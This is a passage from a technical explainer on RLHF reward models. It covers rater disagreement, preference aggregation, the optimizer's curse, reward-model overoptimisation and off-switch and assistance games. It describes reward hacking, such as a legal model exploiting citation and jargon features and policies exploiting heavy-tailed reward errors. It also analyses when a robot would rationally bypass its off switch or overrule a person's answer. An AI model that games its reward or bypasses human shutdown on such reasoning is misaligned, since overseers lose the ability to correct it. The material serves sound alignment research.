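| Mean-and-variance, average score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, risk-averse | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, risk-averse | 13.4% | 66.2% |

In the risk-averse rows, answers are ranked by the 1st percentile of their distributions, which is μ − 2.33s for a bell curve. This is one of several ways to penalise a wide spread. One prompt asked for an encyclopedia article about tools for cutting down a stop sign. The harmful answer had a higher mean than the refusal, but it also had a wider spread because it was both helpful and harmful, so its 1st percentile was lower.

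The improvement came from using the spread of scores cautiously. When answers were compared by average score, both distributional models preferred jailbroken answers more often than the standard model did. The experiment tested only the reward models, so it did not measure how often a chatbot trained on their scores would give harmful answers.

The spread measures disagreement, not lack of data. Siththaranjan and colleagues say their method does not try to model uncertainty from limited data, which calls for other techniques, such as comparing separately trained models. If nobody has compared any answers about shared drives, the network will still output a spread for them, and it may be narrow, so a developer would be wrong to read a narrow spread as confidence.

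### Later models of disagreement

Later work supports the basic idea. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that ordinary reward models predicted similar rewards whether or not annotators agreed, while distributional models could identify divisive answers. Researchers have since worked on two weaknesses of the 2023 method.

Comparisons do not determine the scale of the means and spreads. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. Doubling them would not change which answer has the higher bottom 1% point, but it would change how far a given β lets the policy move. They also found that the estimated means and spreads were strongly correlated in practice, which makes it hard to treat the spread as a separate measure of disagreement.

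Their remedy adds two yes-or-no labels per answer, one for whether it clears a low bar for quality and one for whether it clears a high bar. The probabilities of clearing the two bars give two equations, which can be solved for the answer's mean and standard deviation. With the bars at 0 and 1, an answer that clears the low bar with 84% probability and the high bar with 16% has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.5. If the probabilities are 60% and 40%, the mean is still 0.5, but the standard deviation is about 2.

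On one dataset with split votes, this raised accuracy on the RewardBench test from 73.2% for a plain mean-and-variance model to between 78.4% and 82.1%. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model scored 71.7%. On a second benchmark, the ordinary model scored 59.3%, slightly above the 58.2% for one of the new versions. The extra labels came from other AI models, and the comparison models did not receive them, so some of the gain may come from the additional judgments of quality. The labels also don't directly record how people disagreed about each answer.

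The other weakness is the bell curve. If half of raters give an answer 0 and half give it 4, a bell curve puts the most probability near 2, which nobody gave. *Diffusion Reward Models* describes a network that generates sample scores for an answer, typically 32, so the distribution can have several peaks. For helpfulness, its samples were closer to the spread of human ratings than three simple baselines were. Matching the human distribution required moving its ratings by an average of 0.80 points, compared with 1.03 for the best baseline. For correctness, the results were mixed, and on two of the three distance measures it did slightly worse than giving every answer the dataset's overall distribution of ratings.

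The network gave several peaks for 63% of answers that had received both low and high helpfulness ratings. It also did so for 38% of answers whose ratings were at most one point apart, so several peaks are only weak evidence that people disagree about a particular answer.

### Combining preferences

An assistant that serves many people and can't tell them apart has to combine their preferences somehow. Shirali and colleagues add that a single policy may be better than personalisation when a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. So the fact that RLHF aggregates preferences is not, by itself, a good objection to it.

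The Borda count has a reasonable defence, which is that it limits each person's say, so a small group cannot dominate by caring intensely or claiming to. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Maximising the average benefit would help the low-income students, but someone must decide that their gain of 20 and the others' loss of 1 are on the same scale. Shirali and colleagues favour the average but call the choice a social and policy question, and note that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

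Chidambaram and colleagues propose a different rule, which minimises the largest regret of any group. A group's regret is how much worse off it is than under its own best policy. In the college example, leaving out the grant information gives low-income users a regret of 20, while including it gives the others a regret of 1, so the rule favours including it. On simulated raters based on opinion surveys from four countries, the method reduced the largest regret from 3.18 under standard DPO to 1.73. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes keeping a weighted mixture of reward functions and sampling a policy from it for each request. This preserves variety, which suits creative work. In the college example, however, a mixture that matched the population would mention the grant in about one conversation in five, regardless of who was asking, so most low-income users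 would still not hear about it.

Standard training applies the Borda count, though nobody chose it, and the outcome can depend on which alternatives happened to be in the dataset. This is hard to defend as a fair way to combine preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of work on learning and voting, suggests adapting more voting rules to DPO.

The defence of aggregation also applies only to some kinds of hidden context. A vote may be fair when users want different things, but if half the raters were told to judge helpfulness and the other half harm, the answer to a safety question depends on how many labels of each kind the developer collected. The developer knows which instruction applied to each label, so it can train a separate model on each set and decide explicitly how much each should count.

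## How optimisation selects the score's mistakes

Suppose a reward model's scores are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, but right on average. The score is then a fair guide to the quality of an answer picked at random. But training and selection favour high-scoring answers, and an answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it.

### The winner's overestimate

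Suppose the assistant drafts ten equally good plans for the shared folder. The reward model scores each one with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The top-scoring plan is therefore the one with the largest error. That error averages about 1.5, and this average grows with the number of plans.

| Equally good candidates | Average overestimate of the winner |
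|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

James Smith and Robert Winkler described this effect in 2006 as the optimizer's curse. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that does not assume the options are equally good or the errors are normally distributed. The highest-scoring option scores at least as high as the truly best option but is no better, so its overestimate must be at least as large. The truly best option's overestimate averages zero because that option is not chosen by its score. The highest-scoring option's overestimate therefore averages zero or more.

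When answers differ in quality, selection picks up quality and error together. If both have a standard deviation of 1, the best of 100 answers scores 3.55 on average, of which half is quality and half is error. Choosing it is still much better than choosing at random, but the benefit is half what the score suggests. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the general formula:

average overestimate = s · √(1 − λ) · m(N).

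Here s is the standard deviation of the error, λ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true quality, and m(N) is the figure in the table for N candidates.

Selection also disadvantages options with accurate scores. Arbuzov considers ten bidders for an item that is worth the same to all of them. A bidder who knows its exact value wins only if the other nine all underestimate it, which happens about once in 500 auctions. Similarly, a plan whose score is based on thousands of comparisons would rarely beat nine equally good plans that the reward model scored from almost no data.

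The effect also occurs without competitors. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyses systems that propose changes to themselves, measure the results and keep the changes that seem to help. Suppose a change makes the system worse by 1 unit, and the measurement error averages zero with a standard deviation of 1. If the system keeps the change only when the measured effect is positive, the measurements in those cases are 1.53 units too high on average, so the harmful change looks like an improvement of about half a unit.

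### What knowing the error would change

Smith and Winkler's remedy was to combine each estimate with a prior, a description of how good the options usually are. Suppose true values are normally distributed around 0 with a variance of 1. Answer A scores 2.0 with an error of standard deviation 0.5, and answer B scores 2.5 with an error of standard deviation 2. A system that uses only the scores picks B.

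Bayes' rule gives the expected true value of each answer, called its posterior mean:

posterior mean = score / (1 + s²).

The expected value is 2.0 / 1.25 = 1.6 for A and 2.5 / 5 = 0.5 for B. Picking B therefore loses 1.1 on average, and there is about an 86% chance that A is the better answer. B would need a score above 8 to be the better choice.

The difference is much larger in a trained policy. The RLHF objective is an average of rewards, so averaging over each reward's possible values replaces it with its posterior mean. If β is 0.1 and the two answers were equally likely before training, training on the raw scores makes B about 150 times as likely as A, while training on the posterior means makes A about 60,000 times as likely as B.

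This reversal happens only because the two errors differ in size. If every score had an error of the same size, the correction would shrink all the scores by the same factor and leave their order unchanged. Halving every score has the same effect on the policy as doubling β, so a KL penalty of the right strength can correct for an error that is the same size everywhere. But no single β can correct for errors that differ in size, and in this example B stays ahead of A at every value of β.

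Some training methods make the problem worse. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning for language models, samples several answers to a prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's average. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four answers to a request for a brief, practical tip. A concise, useful answer scores 8. A long answer full of bold type and buzzwords, which the reward model cannot judge reliably, scores 20. This raises the group's average to 9, so training makes the useful answer less likely and the long one much more likely. Without the long answer, the average would have been about 5.3, and training would have made the useful answer more likely.

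A weakness of the Bayesian correction is that it needs a prior and an error size for each score. Ben-Haim asks where a decision-maker would get them. If someone wrongly set B's error at 0.5, B's posterior mean would be 2.0 and B would still beat A.

### Overoptimisation as first measured

Further optimisation can still improve true quality even though the winner's score is an overestimate. With independent, normally distributed errors of equal size, a higher score always means higher expected quality, so true quality would keep rising as optimisation continued, but more slowly than the score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derived this result, but in its experiments true quality rose at first and eventually fell.

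Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for human raters, because tracking true quality with people would have been very expensive. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised answers against a proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores. The answer with the higher gold score was always labelled as better, so the labels contained no random choices or disagreement. Any errors came from the proxies' failure to reproduce the gold model's scores.

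The experiments optimised against the proxy score in two ways, best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning. In best-of-n selection, the policy writes n answers and returns the one with the highest proxy score. KL divergence measured how far each method moved the policy from the starting model. For best-of-n, it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.4 for 10 answers, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000.

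Write d for the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

The fitted numbers a and b differ between the two methods. Roughly, a measures how quickly the gold score improves at first, and b measures how strongly further optimisation counteracts that improvement. Under the best-of-n curve, the gold score rises by a²/(4b) to its peak at d = a/(2b), then returns to its starting value at d = a/b. Halving b doubles both the height of the peak and the distance to it. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

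Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they allowed more optimisation before the decline and reached higher peaks. More comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Policy size mattered much less. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning did not improve the gold score at any distance from the starting model. The penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier, though Gao and colleagues warned that this result could depend on their training settings.

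They attributed the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy might keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. If this explanation is right, fresh labels on the policy's new answers should reduce the decline. Under some simplifying assumptions, their curve predicts that splitting the same training into k rounds, with a new proxy for each, adds b · d · log k to the final gold score.

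### Evidence from newer systems

These experiments used old models from the GPT-3 family, but later work has found the same rise and fall in other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to results from DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, adds that overoptimisation can begin before training finishes one pass through the data. The common practice of stopping after one pass therefore doesn't rule it out.

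Rubrics have the same problem. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini grading its answers against rubrics. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on a separate set of hard medical questions, graded by both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600.

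The stronger judge also makes mistakes. A constant bias could not make its score fall while the training judge's score rose, but a bias that changed with the policy could. Yang and colleagues therefore also checked which criteria the training judge wrongly marked as met, and found signs that the policy was relying on template-like shortcuts. Randomly leaving out about half of each rubric's criteria at every training step makes such shortcuts less dependable. This reduced the fall on science questions to 16.4 points, but most of the decline remained.

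How much optimisation a reward model can support depends on how much data it has. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the improvement in true quality:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the KL divergence the policy is allowed from the starting model, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting model cannot raise the limit. The logarithm grows so slowly that, if p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 37%.

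The derivation assumes that the qualities of different answers are independent, so a comparison gives no information about answers outside it. Real reward models generalise between similar answers, so Aouad and colleagues tested the pattern with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n selection achieved at any n up to 8,192. These peaks closely followed the square root of log M, even when random noise changed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxies, log M fitted about equally well, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form.

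Even modest selection can bring little benefit. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) tested 14 scoring methods, one of which only measured length, on five benchmarks with checkable answers. Each method selected the highest-scoring of 32 answers. In 30 of the 70 tests, the selected answers were correct less often than those from a rule that ignored the scores and always took the answer in the same position, such as the seventh. The comparison somewhat favours this rule, because it used whichever position had turned out best, partly by luck. Still, a useful scoring method should beat it comfortably.

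### When a KL penalty is enough

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, work out when a KL penalty can protect against errors in the score. They treat the score as true quality plus an error, and show that the protection depends on how common extreme errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t, and light-tailed otherwise. The normal distribution is light-tailed.

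If quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, the policy that maximises the penalised score improves true quality. Weakening the penalty then lets true quality rise without limit, provided quality itself has no upper limit.

With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model. For example, suppose the chance that the starting model's answer scores above t is 1/t³. A policy could behave like the starting model 99% of the time and otherwise give answers that score above 1,000. This adds at least 10 to the average score with a KL divergence of about 0.15, less than the 0.19 for choosing the better of two answers. Giving answers that score above a million once in every 100,000 replies adds at least as much, with a KL divergence of about 0.0003. If those high scores come from errors, the policy is no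 better than the starting model.

The same approach fails with a light tail because extreme answers are much rarer. If the chance of a score above t is e^(−t), adding 10 to the average this way requires a KL divergence of about 10 in both cases.

Kwa and colleagues prove that such bad policies exist, but not that training will find them. They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found little sign of them. Scores for 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model were approximately normal. They also searched for text that one of the reward models, Starling 7B-alpha, would overrate. The best text they found scored only about 2 points above average, and using it in 1% of replies would have required a KL divergence of more than 13. But they could not search every possible text, and future reward models might behave differently.

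If errors are light-tailed, the fall in quality that Gao and colleagues saw needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely one is that error and quality are not independent. In their example, true quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Answers within one standard deviation of average quality get an error with a standard deviation of 2, and all others get no error. The score is then unbiased at every level of quality, and its errors are light-tailed. But the highest scores almost all belong to answers of middling quality with large errors, so under extreme selection the chosen answer is no better than average.

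Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show how this can produce a rise followed by a fall. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers are both normally distributed. Right answers have the higher mean, but the scores of wrong answers vary more. With few candidates, the difference in means matters most and selection helps. With many, the highest score comes from the more variable group, which is the wrong answers. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

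n = exp((μ_right − μ_wrong)² / (2 · (σ_wrong − σ_right)²)),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each group's scores. If the means are 1 and 0 and the standard deviations are 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, this is about 7 candidates. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.25, it is about 3,000. The formula gives only a rough scale, but it shows how much the safe amount of selection depends on the difference in spread.

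A small test can therefore be misleading. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) simulated a reward model that ranks the very best answers in reverse order. Performance could look acceptable while the policy stayed close to the starting model, but it collapsed as the KL divergence between them grew, because the policy increasingly chose answers that the reward model had misranked.

Theoretical work on learning from fixed datasets supports a similar conclusion. Huang and colleagues explain that guarantees for standard methods typically require data that cover every policy training might choose, including bad ones. Methods that lower the reward where data are sparse need coverage only of the good policy they are trying to match. Training can therefore avoid some overoptimisation with the same comparisons if it accounts for where they are sparse.

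### An uncertain score and a badly written one

People often call it "reward hacking" whenever a policy earns a high reward without doing what its developers wanted, even if the score contains no estimation error. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose reward depended on surface features such as citations and legal jargon. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while a measure of true performance stayed near zero.

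On a graph, this looks much like overoptimisation, but the cause is different. The reward measured the surface features as its designers intended, and the model learned to produce them. Adding an error estimate to each score would not have helped, because the scores accurately measured the wrong thing and the developers would have needed a different reward.

In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the proxy was trained to predict the right thing, but its predictions were sometimes wrong. More comparisons improved them, and knowing which scores were unreliable could have changed which answers the policy should favour, as with A and B.

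A learned reward model can have both problems, since raters' choices can be a poor guide to what they value. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out this mismatch between choices and values, because they define true quality as the gold model's score.

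## When uncertainty about values should change what an agent does

An agent's uncertainty about what people want should affect its actions only if it can learn more before acting. If it can't, it loses nothing by averaging the rewards it considers possible and treating the average as the true reward. If it can learn more, for instance by asking a question, treating the average as the true reward can lead it to the wrong action.

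### When the average reward is enough

Suppose an agent has several candidate reward functions and a probability for each. A policy π determines how often each outcome occurs. Write w(o) for how often it leads to outcome o. The policy's value under a reward function R is then

V(π, R) = Σ w(o) · R(o),

where the sum runs over all outcomes. The frequencies w(o) are the same whichever reward function is correct, so averaging over the candidates gives

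E[V(π, R)] = Σ w(o) · E[R(o)] = V(π, E[R]).

A policy's expected value is therefore its value under the average reward, so the policy that is best for the average reward has the highest expected value. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir proved this for Markov decision processes, the standard model of tasks in which an agent takes a sequence of actions. A KL penalty does not change the result, because it depends on the policy but not on the reward.

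Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) note in *The Off-Switch Game* that much AI research leaves out uncertainty about rewards. They point out that this omission is justified only if the agent cannot learn more about its reward.

For the shared folder, suppose the assistant considers two possibilities:

| Action | Group wants the files deleted (90%) | Group does not (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
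| Delete | +10 | −40 | +5 |
| Archive | +3 | +3 | +3 |

Deleting has the higher average, so an assistant that has to act now should delete. Its uncertainty affects this choice only through the two averages.

Choosing by average reward can lead to a different action than choosing by the most likely reward function. The most likely reward function gives deletion a value of 10, twice the average. Deleting is the better choice by either measure here, but if an unwanted deletion had a reward of -80 instead of -40, the average for deleting would fall to 1 and archiving would be better. Deleting would still be better under the most likely reward function, however bad the unlikely case became.

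Ordinary reward-model training uses maximum likelihood instead of computing the average. If all reward functions were equally plausible beforehand, this gives the most likely one. Ramachandran and Amir warn that when the distribution over reward functions has several peaks, the most likely function represents it less well than the mean does. So even an agent that cannot ask questions may do worse by relying on a standard point estimate.

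Averaging also requires all the candidate rewards to be on one scale, which people's choices alone may not determine, as in the college-aid example. Doubling both figures in the "does not" column, to −80 and +6, would leave that group's choices the same but change the averages to +1 for deleting and +3.3 for archiving. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, handle this by fixing the total size of the weights in every reward function. This constraint is a convention, and the data do not show whether it is right.

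An agent may also have reason to care about more than the average. Brown and Niekum estimate how far a policy might fall short of the best one in a bad case, such as the 95th percentile of its possible shortfalls. Deleting falls 43 short if the group wanted the files, while archiving never falls more than 7 short, so an assistant that ranked actions this way would archive. In one of their examples, a hospital robot that has learned from demonstrations to lift patients out of bed could request more demonstrations until its estimated shortfall was acceptably low.

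### What a question is worth

Now suppose the assistant can ask the group first, and that the interruption costs 1. If the group answers truthfully, the assistant deletes in the 90% case and archives in the 10% case, for an expected value of

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 3 − 1 = 8.3.

Deleting right away is worth only 5, so the assistant should ask. An assistant certain that the group wants the files deleted would not ask, because it expects 10 from deleting right away and 9 from asking first.

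This choice depends on more than the average rewards. An assistant that is certain that deletion is worth exactly 5 has the same averages as the uncertain one, but asking a question would only lower its reward from 5 to 4.

The derivation above fails here because it assumed that how often each outcome occurs does not depend on which reward function is correct. Once the assistant can ask, that assumption is false, because the assistant deletes only when deletion is worth 10. If it treated the answer as unrelated to the reward, with a 90% chance of "yes", it would value each deletion at the average of 5. It would then put the value of asking at 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 3 − 1 = 3.8, less than the 5 it expects from deleting at once. The correct value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 3 − 1 = 8.3, which is 4.5 higher because a "yes" means that deletion is worth 10.

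The value of information is how much better an agent expects to do if it learns something before acting. In this example it is 9.3 − 5 = 4.3 before counting the interruption, so the assistant should ask as long as the interruption reduces the expected value by less than that.

I. J. Good proved a general result about this in 1967, which Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, sets out. Write e for something the agent might learn, and take each maximum over the available actions a. Then

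Σ P(e) · max E[U(a) | e] ≥ max E[U(a)].

An agent cannot expect to do worse by learning more, because it can still take the action it would have chosen anyway. The theorem behind this claim assumes that learning is free, that the agent maximises expected utility, and that it is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Neth doubts that AI systems will meet these conditions. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and an agent that gives extra weight to worst cases may refuse free information because it might be misleading.

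Uncertainty alone does not make a question worth asking. If deletion were worth either 5 or 15, the assistant would be unsure of the reward but should delete in both cases, so the answer would not change what it does. In the original example, even a small doubt justifies asking because an unwanted deletion would do so much harm. If p is the probability that the group does not want the files deleted, asking is better than deleting when 43p is greater than 1, which means p is above about 2.3%. Once p passes about 86%, the assistant should archive without asking.

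An assistant that is 95% sure should therefore ask, and one that is 99% sure should not. If an assistant should be 95% sure but is 99% sure, it skips the question and loses 1.15 on average. The decision depends on how accurate its confidence is, as well as on the stakes.

In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024) use a closely related measure, Bayesian regret, which is how much an agent expects to lose compared with one that knows the true reward. For an assistant that deletes without asking, this regret is the same 4.3. They prove that if an agent can bring this regret to zero in every environment it might face, the average reward gives it an optimal policy in all of them.

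They also use regret to decide what to learn next. In one of their tasks, a system watches an expert walk through a maze with three possible goals and infers where the goals are. In a fixed maze the expert always walks to the nearest goal, so watching more walks reveals nothing about the other two. The system therefore picks new mazes in which it expects its current estimate to perform worst.

### The off-switch game

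Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied this reasoning to shutdown. In their game, a robot is considering an action whose value to a person is U. The person knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution for it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- act at once, bypassing the person's off switch, for a payoff of U
- switch itself off, for a payoff of 0
- propose the action and wait, after which the person either lets it go ahead, for a payoff of U, or switches the robot off, for a payoff of 0

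The robot's goal is to maximise the person's utility, so both receive the same payoff. Write h(U) for the probability that the person lets the action go ahead. The robot's incentive to wait is the difference between the value of waiting and the value of its best alternative:

Δ = E[h(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0}.

A rational person allows the action whenever U is at least zero and stops it otherwise. Let G be the expected gain from good actions, which counts U when it is positive and zero otherwise. Let L be the expected loss from bad ones, counted in the same way. Waiting is then worth G, and acting is worth G − L, so

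Δ = G − max{G − L, 0} = min{L, G}.

By Theorem 1 of the paper, the value of waiting is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Waiting avoids the loss L if the robot would otherwise have acted, and earns the gain G if it would otherwise have switched itself off.

Neth illustrates the theorem with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. A robot assistant could book an expensive hotel for Alice, and it thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the robot proposes the booking first, Alice accepts 60% of the time, and the bookings she accepts are worth 30 on average, so proposing is worth 18. Even if the range were −10 to 90, so that the robot was 90% sure she would want the hotel, proposing would still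 be better, because it would be worth 40.5 on average and booking at once would be worth 40.

Waiting has an advantage only if the robot treats the person's decision as evidence about U. If the robot assumes the off switch is pressed at random, waiting is never better than the best alternative.

A robot that is certain about U gains nothing from waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that such a robot will wait only if the person is perfectly rational, and even then it has no preference for waiting. If the robot is certain the action is worth 1 and there is any chance that the person will stop it by mistake, it does better by bypassing the switch. An agent that treats an estimated reward as known is in the same position.

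### When the person makes mistakes

People can press the wrong button, and an agent should sometimes take that into account. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler would not know when to stop it, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

They model a person who makes more mistakes when less is at stake:

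h(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/t)).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula for a choice between acting and doing nothing, where t is the amount of noise. At t = 1, the person wrongly stops an action worth 1 about 27% of the time and an action worth 5 less than 1% of the time. If the robot's belief about U is normally distributed with mean 1, its incentive to wait is as follows.

| Standard deviation of the robot's belief | Δ with a rational person | Δ with a noisy person (t = 1) |
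|---|---|---|
| 0 (certain) | 0 | −0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | −0.23 |
| 1 | 0.08 | −0.13 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

With a rational person, more uncertainty always makes waiting more attractive in this table. With a noisy person, the robot waits only if it is uncertain enough for the person's judgment to be worth the mistakes. Theorem 2 of the paper separates the two effects for a normal belief with mean μ and standard deviation s:

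Δ = s² · E[h′(U)] − |μ| · P(overruled).

Here h′ is the slope of h, so E[h′(U)] measures how strongly the person's decision responds to the action's value. The other term is what the robot would lose if the person overruled its best guess just as often but at random. For a standard deviation of 1 and a noisy person, the formula gives 0.178 − 0.303, or about −0.13.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extended the analysis to any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human mistakes. Under the paper's assumptions, a robot that would otherwise act should skip asking only if it expects to lose more from the person blocking good actions than it would gain from the person blocking bad ones.

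In the folder example, suppose each answer is wrong with probability e and the assistant always follows it. Asking is then worth 8.3 − 10.6e, which is better than deleting at once if fewer than about 31% of answers are wrong. The hotel example is much more sensitive to wrong answers. Neth calculates that if the value of the booking lies between −10 and 90, the robot should book without asking when Alice's answer is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time. This threshold is lower because an unwanted booking loses 5 on average, while an unwanted deletion loses 40.

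Neth uses this to distinguish learning from deferring. Suppose 2% of Alice's answers are wrong. If she says no, there is still about a 16% chance that she would like the hotel, and the robot expects the booking to be worth about 2.8. A robot that is free to choose after hearing her answer would book anyway. This is consistent with Good's theorem, because the robot never does worse by listening, but it ignores her answer. In the folder example, the assistant would delete after a "no" only if more than about 41% of answers were wrong.

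Overruling Alice is sensible from the robot's point of view, and if its beliefs are accurate, it will usually be right. Neth also considers a higher-stakes case, in which a robot might be confident in a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange, and go ahead without asking because it expects some answers to be wrong. People would want it to ask, but whether it does depends on the probabilities it started with.

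Making a robot less certain than the evidence warrants would make it defer more, but also make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but worse at choosing what to propose, and this loss of usefulness grew when it had more actions to choose from. They conclude that an agent will be difficult to correct if it is overconfident and ineffective if it is underconfident.

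*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a robot that estimates a person's utilities from the preferences they communicate. When the person is not fully rational, the robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain. The paper warns against building AI systems on machine learning models that do not account for uncertainty.

A perfectly rational person can still be wrong for lack of information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models an AI and a person who may each know things the other does not. The AI can always defer to a rational person who knows everything relevant, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything itself. When neither knows everything, the best joint strategy sometimes has the AI bypass the off switch. So although doubt about values gives an agent a reason to defer, doubt about whether the person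 has the relevant facts can outweigh it.

### Assistance games

The off-switch game lasts one round and allows one kind of question. An assistance game is a more general model in which a person and a machine share one reward that only the person knows at the start. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the model and gave it the same name as the paper. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out a reward function from someone's behaviour.

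The reward in the game is a function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) of the situation s, the person's action a_H, the robot's action a_R, and a parameter θ that describes what the person wants. Both players know how likely each value of θ is, but only the person sees the actual value. At each step, both observe the situation, choose their actions, see what the other did and receive the same reward. They try to maximise the total reward, in which later rewards may count for less.

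Sharing a person's reward is different from copying their desires. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn to bring them coffee, not to want coffee itself. Both the person and the robot gain when the robot understands θ, so the person has a reason to teach and the robot to learn without a separate reward for doing so.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists three principles behind this design. The robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

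An example from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows how the average-reward result applies. A person and a robot make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The person first makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then chooses to make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each, and the game ends.

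When the robot acts, it has nothing more to learn, so it should maximise the average reward. Without any evidence, the average θ is 0.5, so the robot should make 50 of each, for an expected value of 50, even though this mix is best for only about 11% of the possible values of θ.

Suppose instead that the person makes two staples if θ is below one third, two paperclips if it is above two thirds, and one of each otherwise. If the robot sees two staples, its average for θ becomes one sixth, and 90 staples are worth 75 on average. Averaged over all three cases, the robot's expected value rises from 50 to about 66.7. Knowing θ exactly would raise it only to 67.8, so seeing one action gives the robot nearly all the benefit of knowing θ.

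The person can do better by choosing actions that teach the robot what they value. Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth slightly more than one of each item (1.02 versus 1), so someone working alone would make two staples. But if the robot interpreted this as a strong preference for staples, it would make 90 of them, worth 45.9. By making one of each, the person gives up 0.02 now and leads the robot to make 50 of each, worth 50.

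If a robot that learns from demonstrations assumes that people always take the best immediate action, it may misread a user who is trying to teach it.

In ordinary RLHF, as in the office-supplies game, learning comes before acting. But an assistant can often learn more while it works, by asking a question or noticing that someone has reversed a change. In a full assistance game, the best strategy depends on the current situation and on the robot's whole distribution over θ, not just its average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding this strategy is equivalent to solving a planning problem for a single agent with incomplete information. This is much easier than solving cooperative games in general but still hard, and applying the idea to large language models adds further difficulties.

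### Fully updated deference

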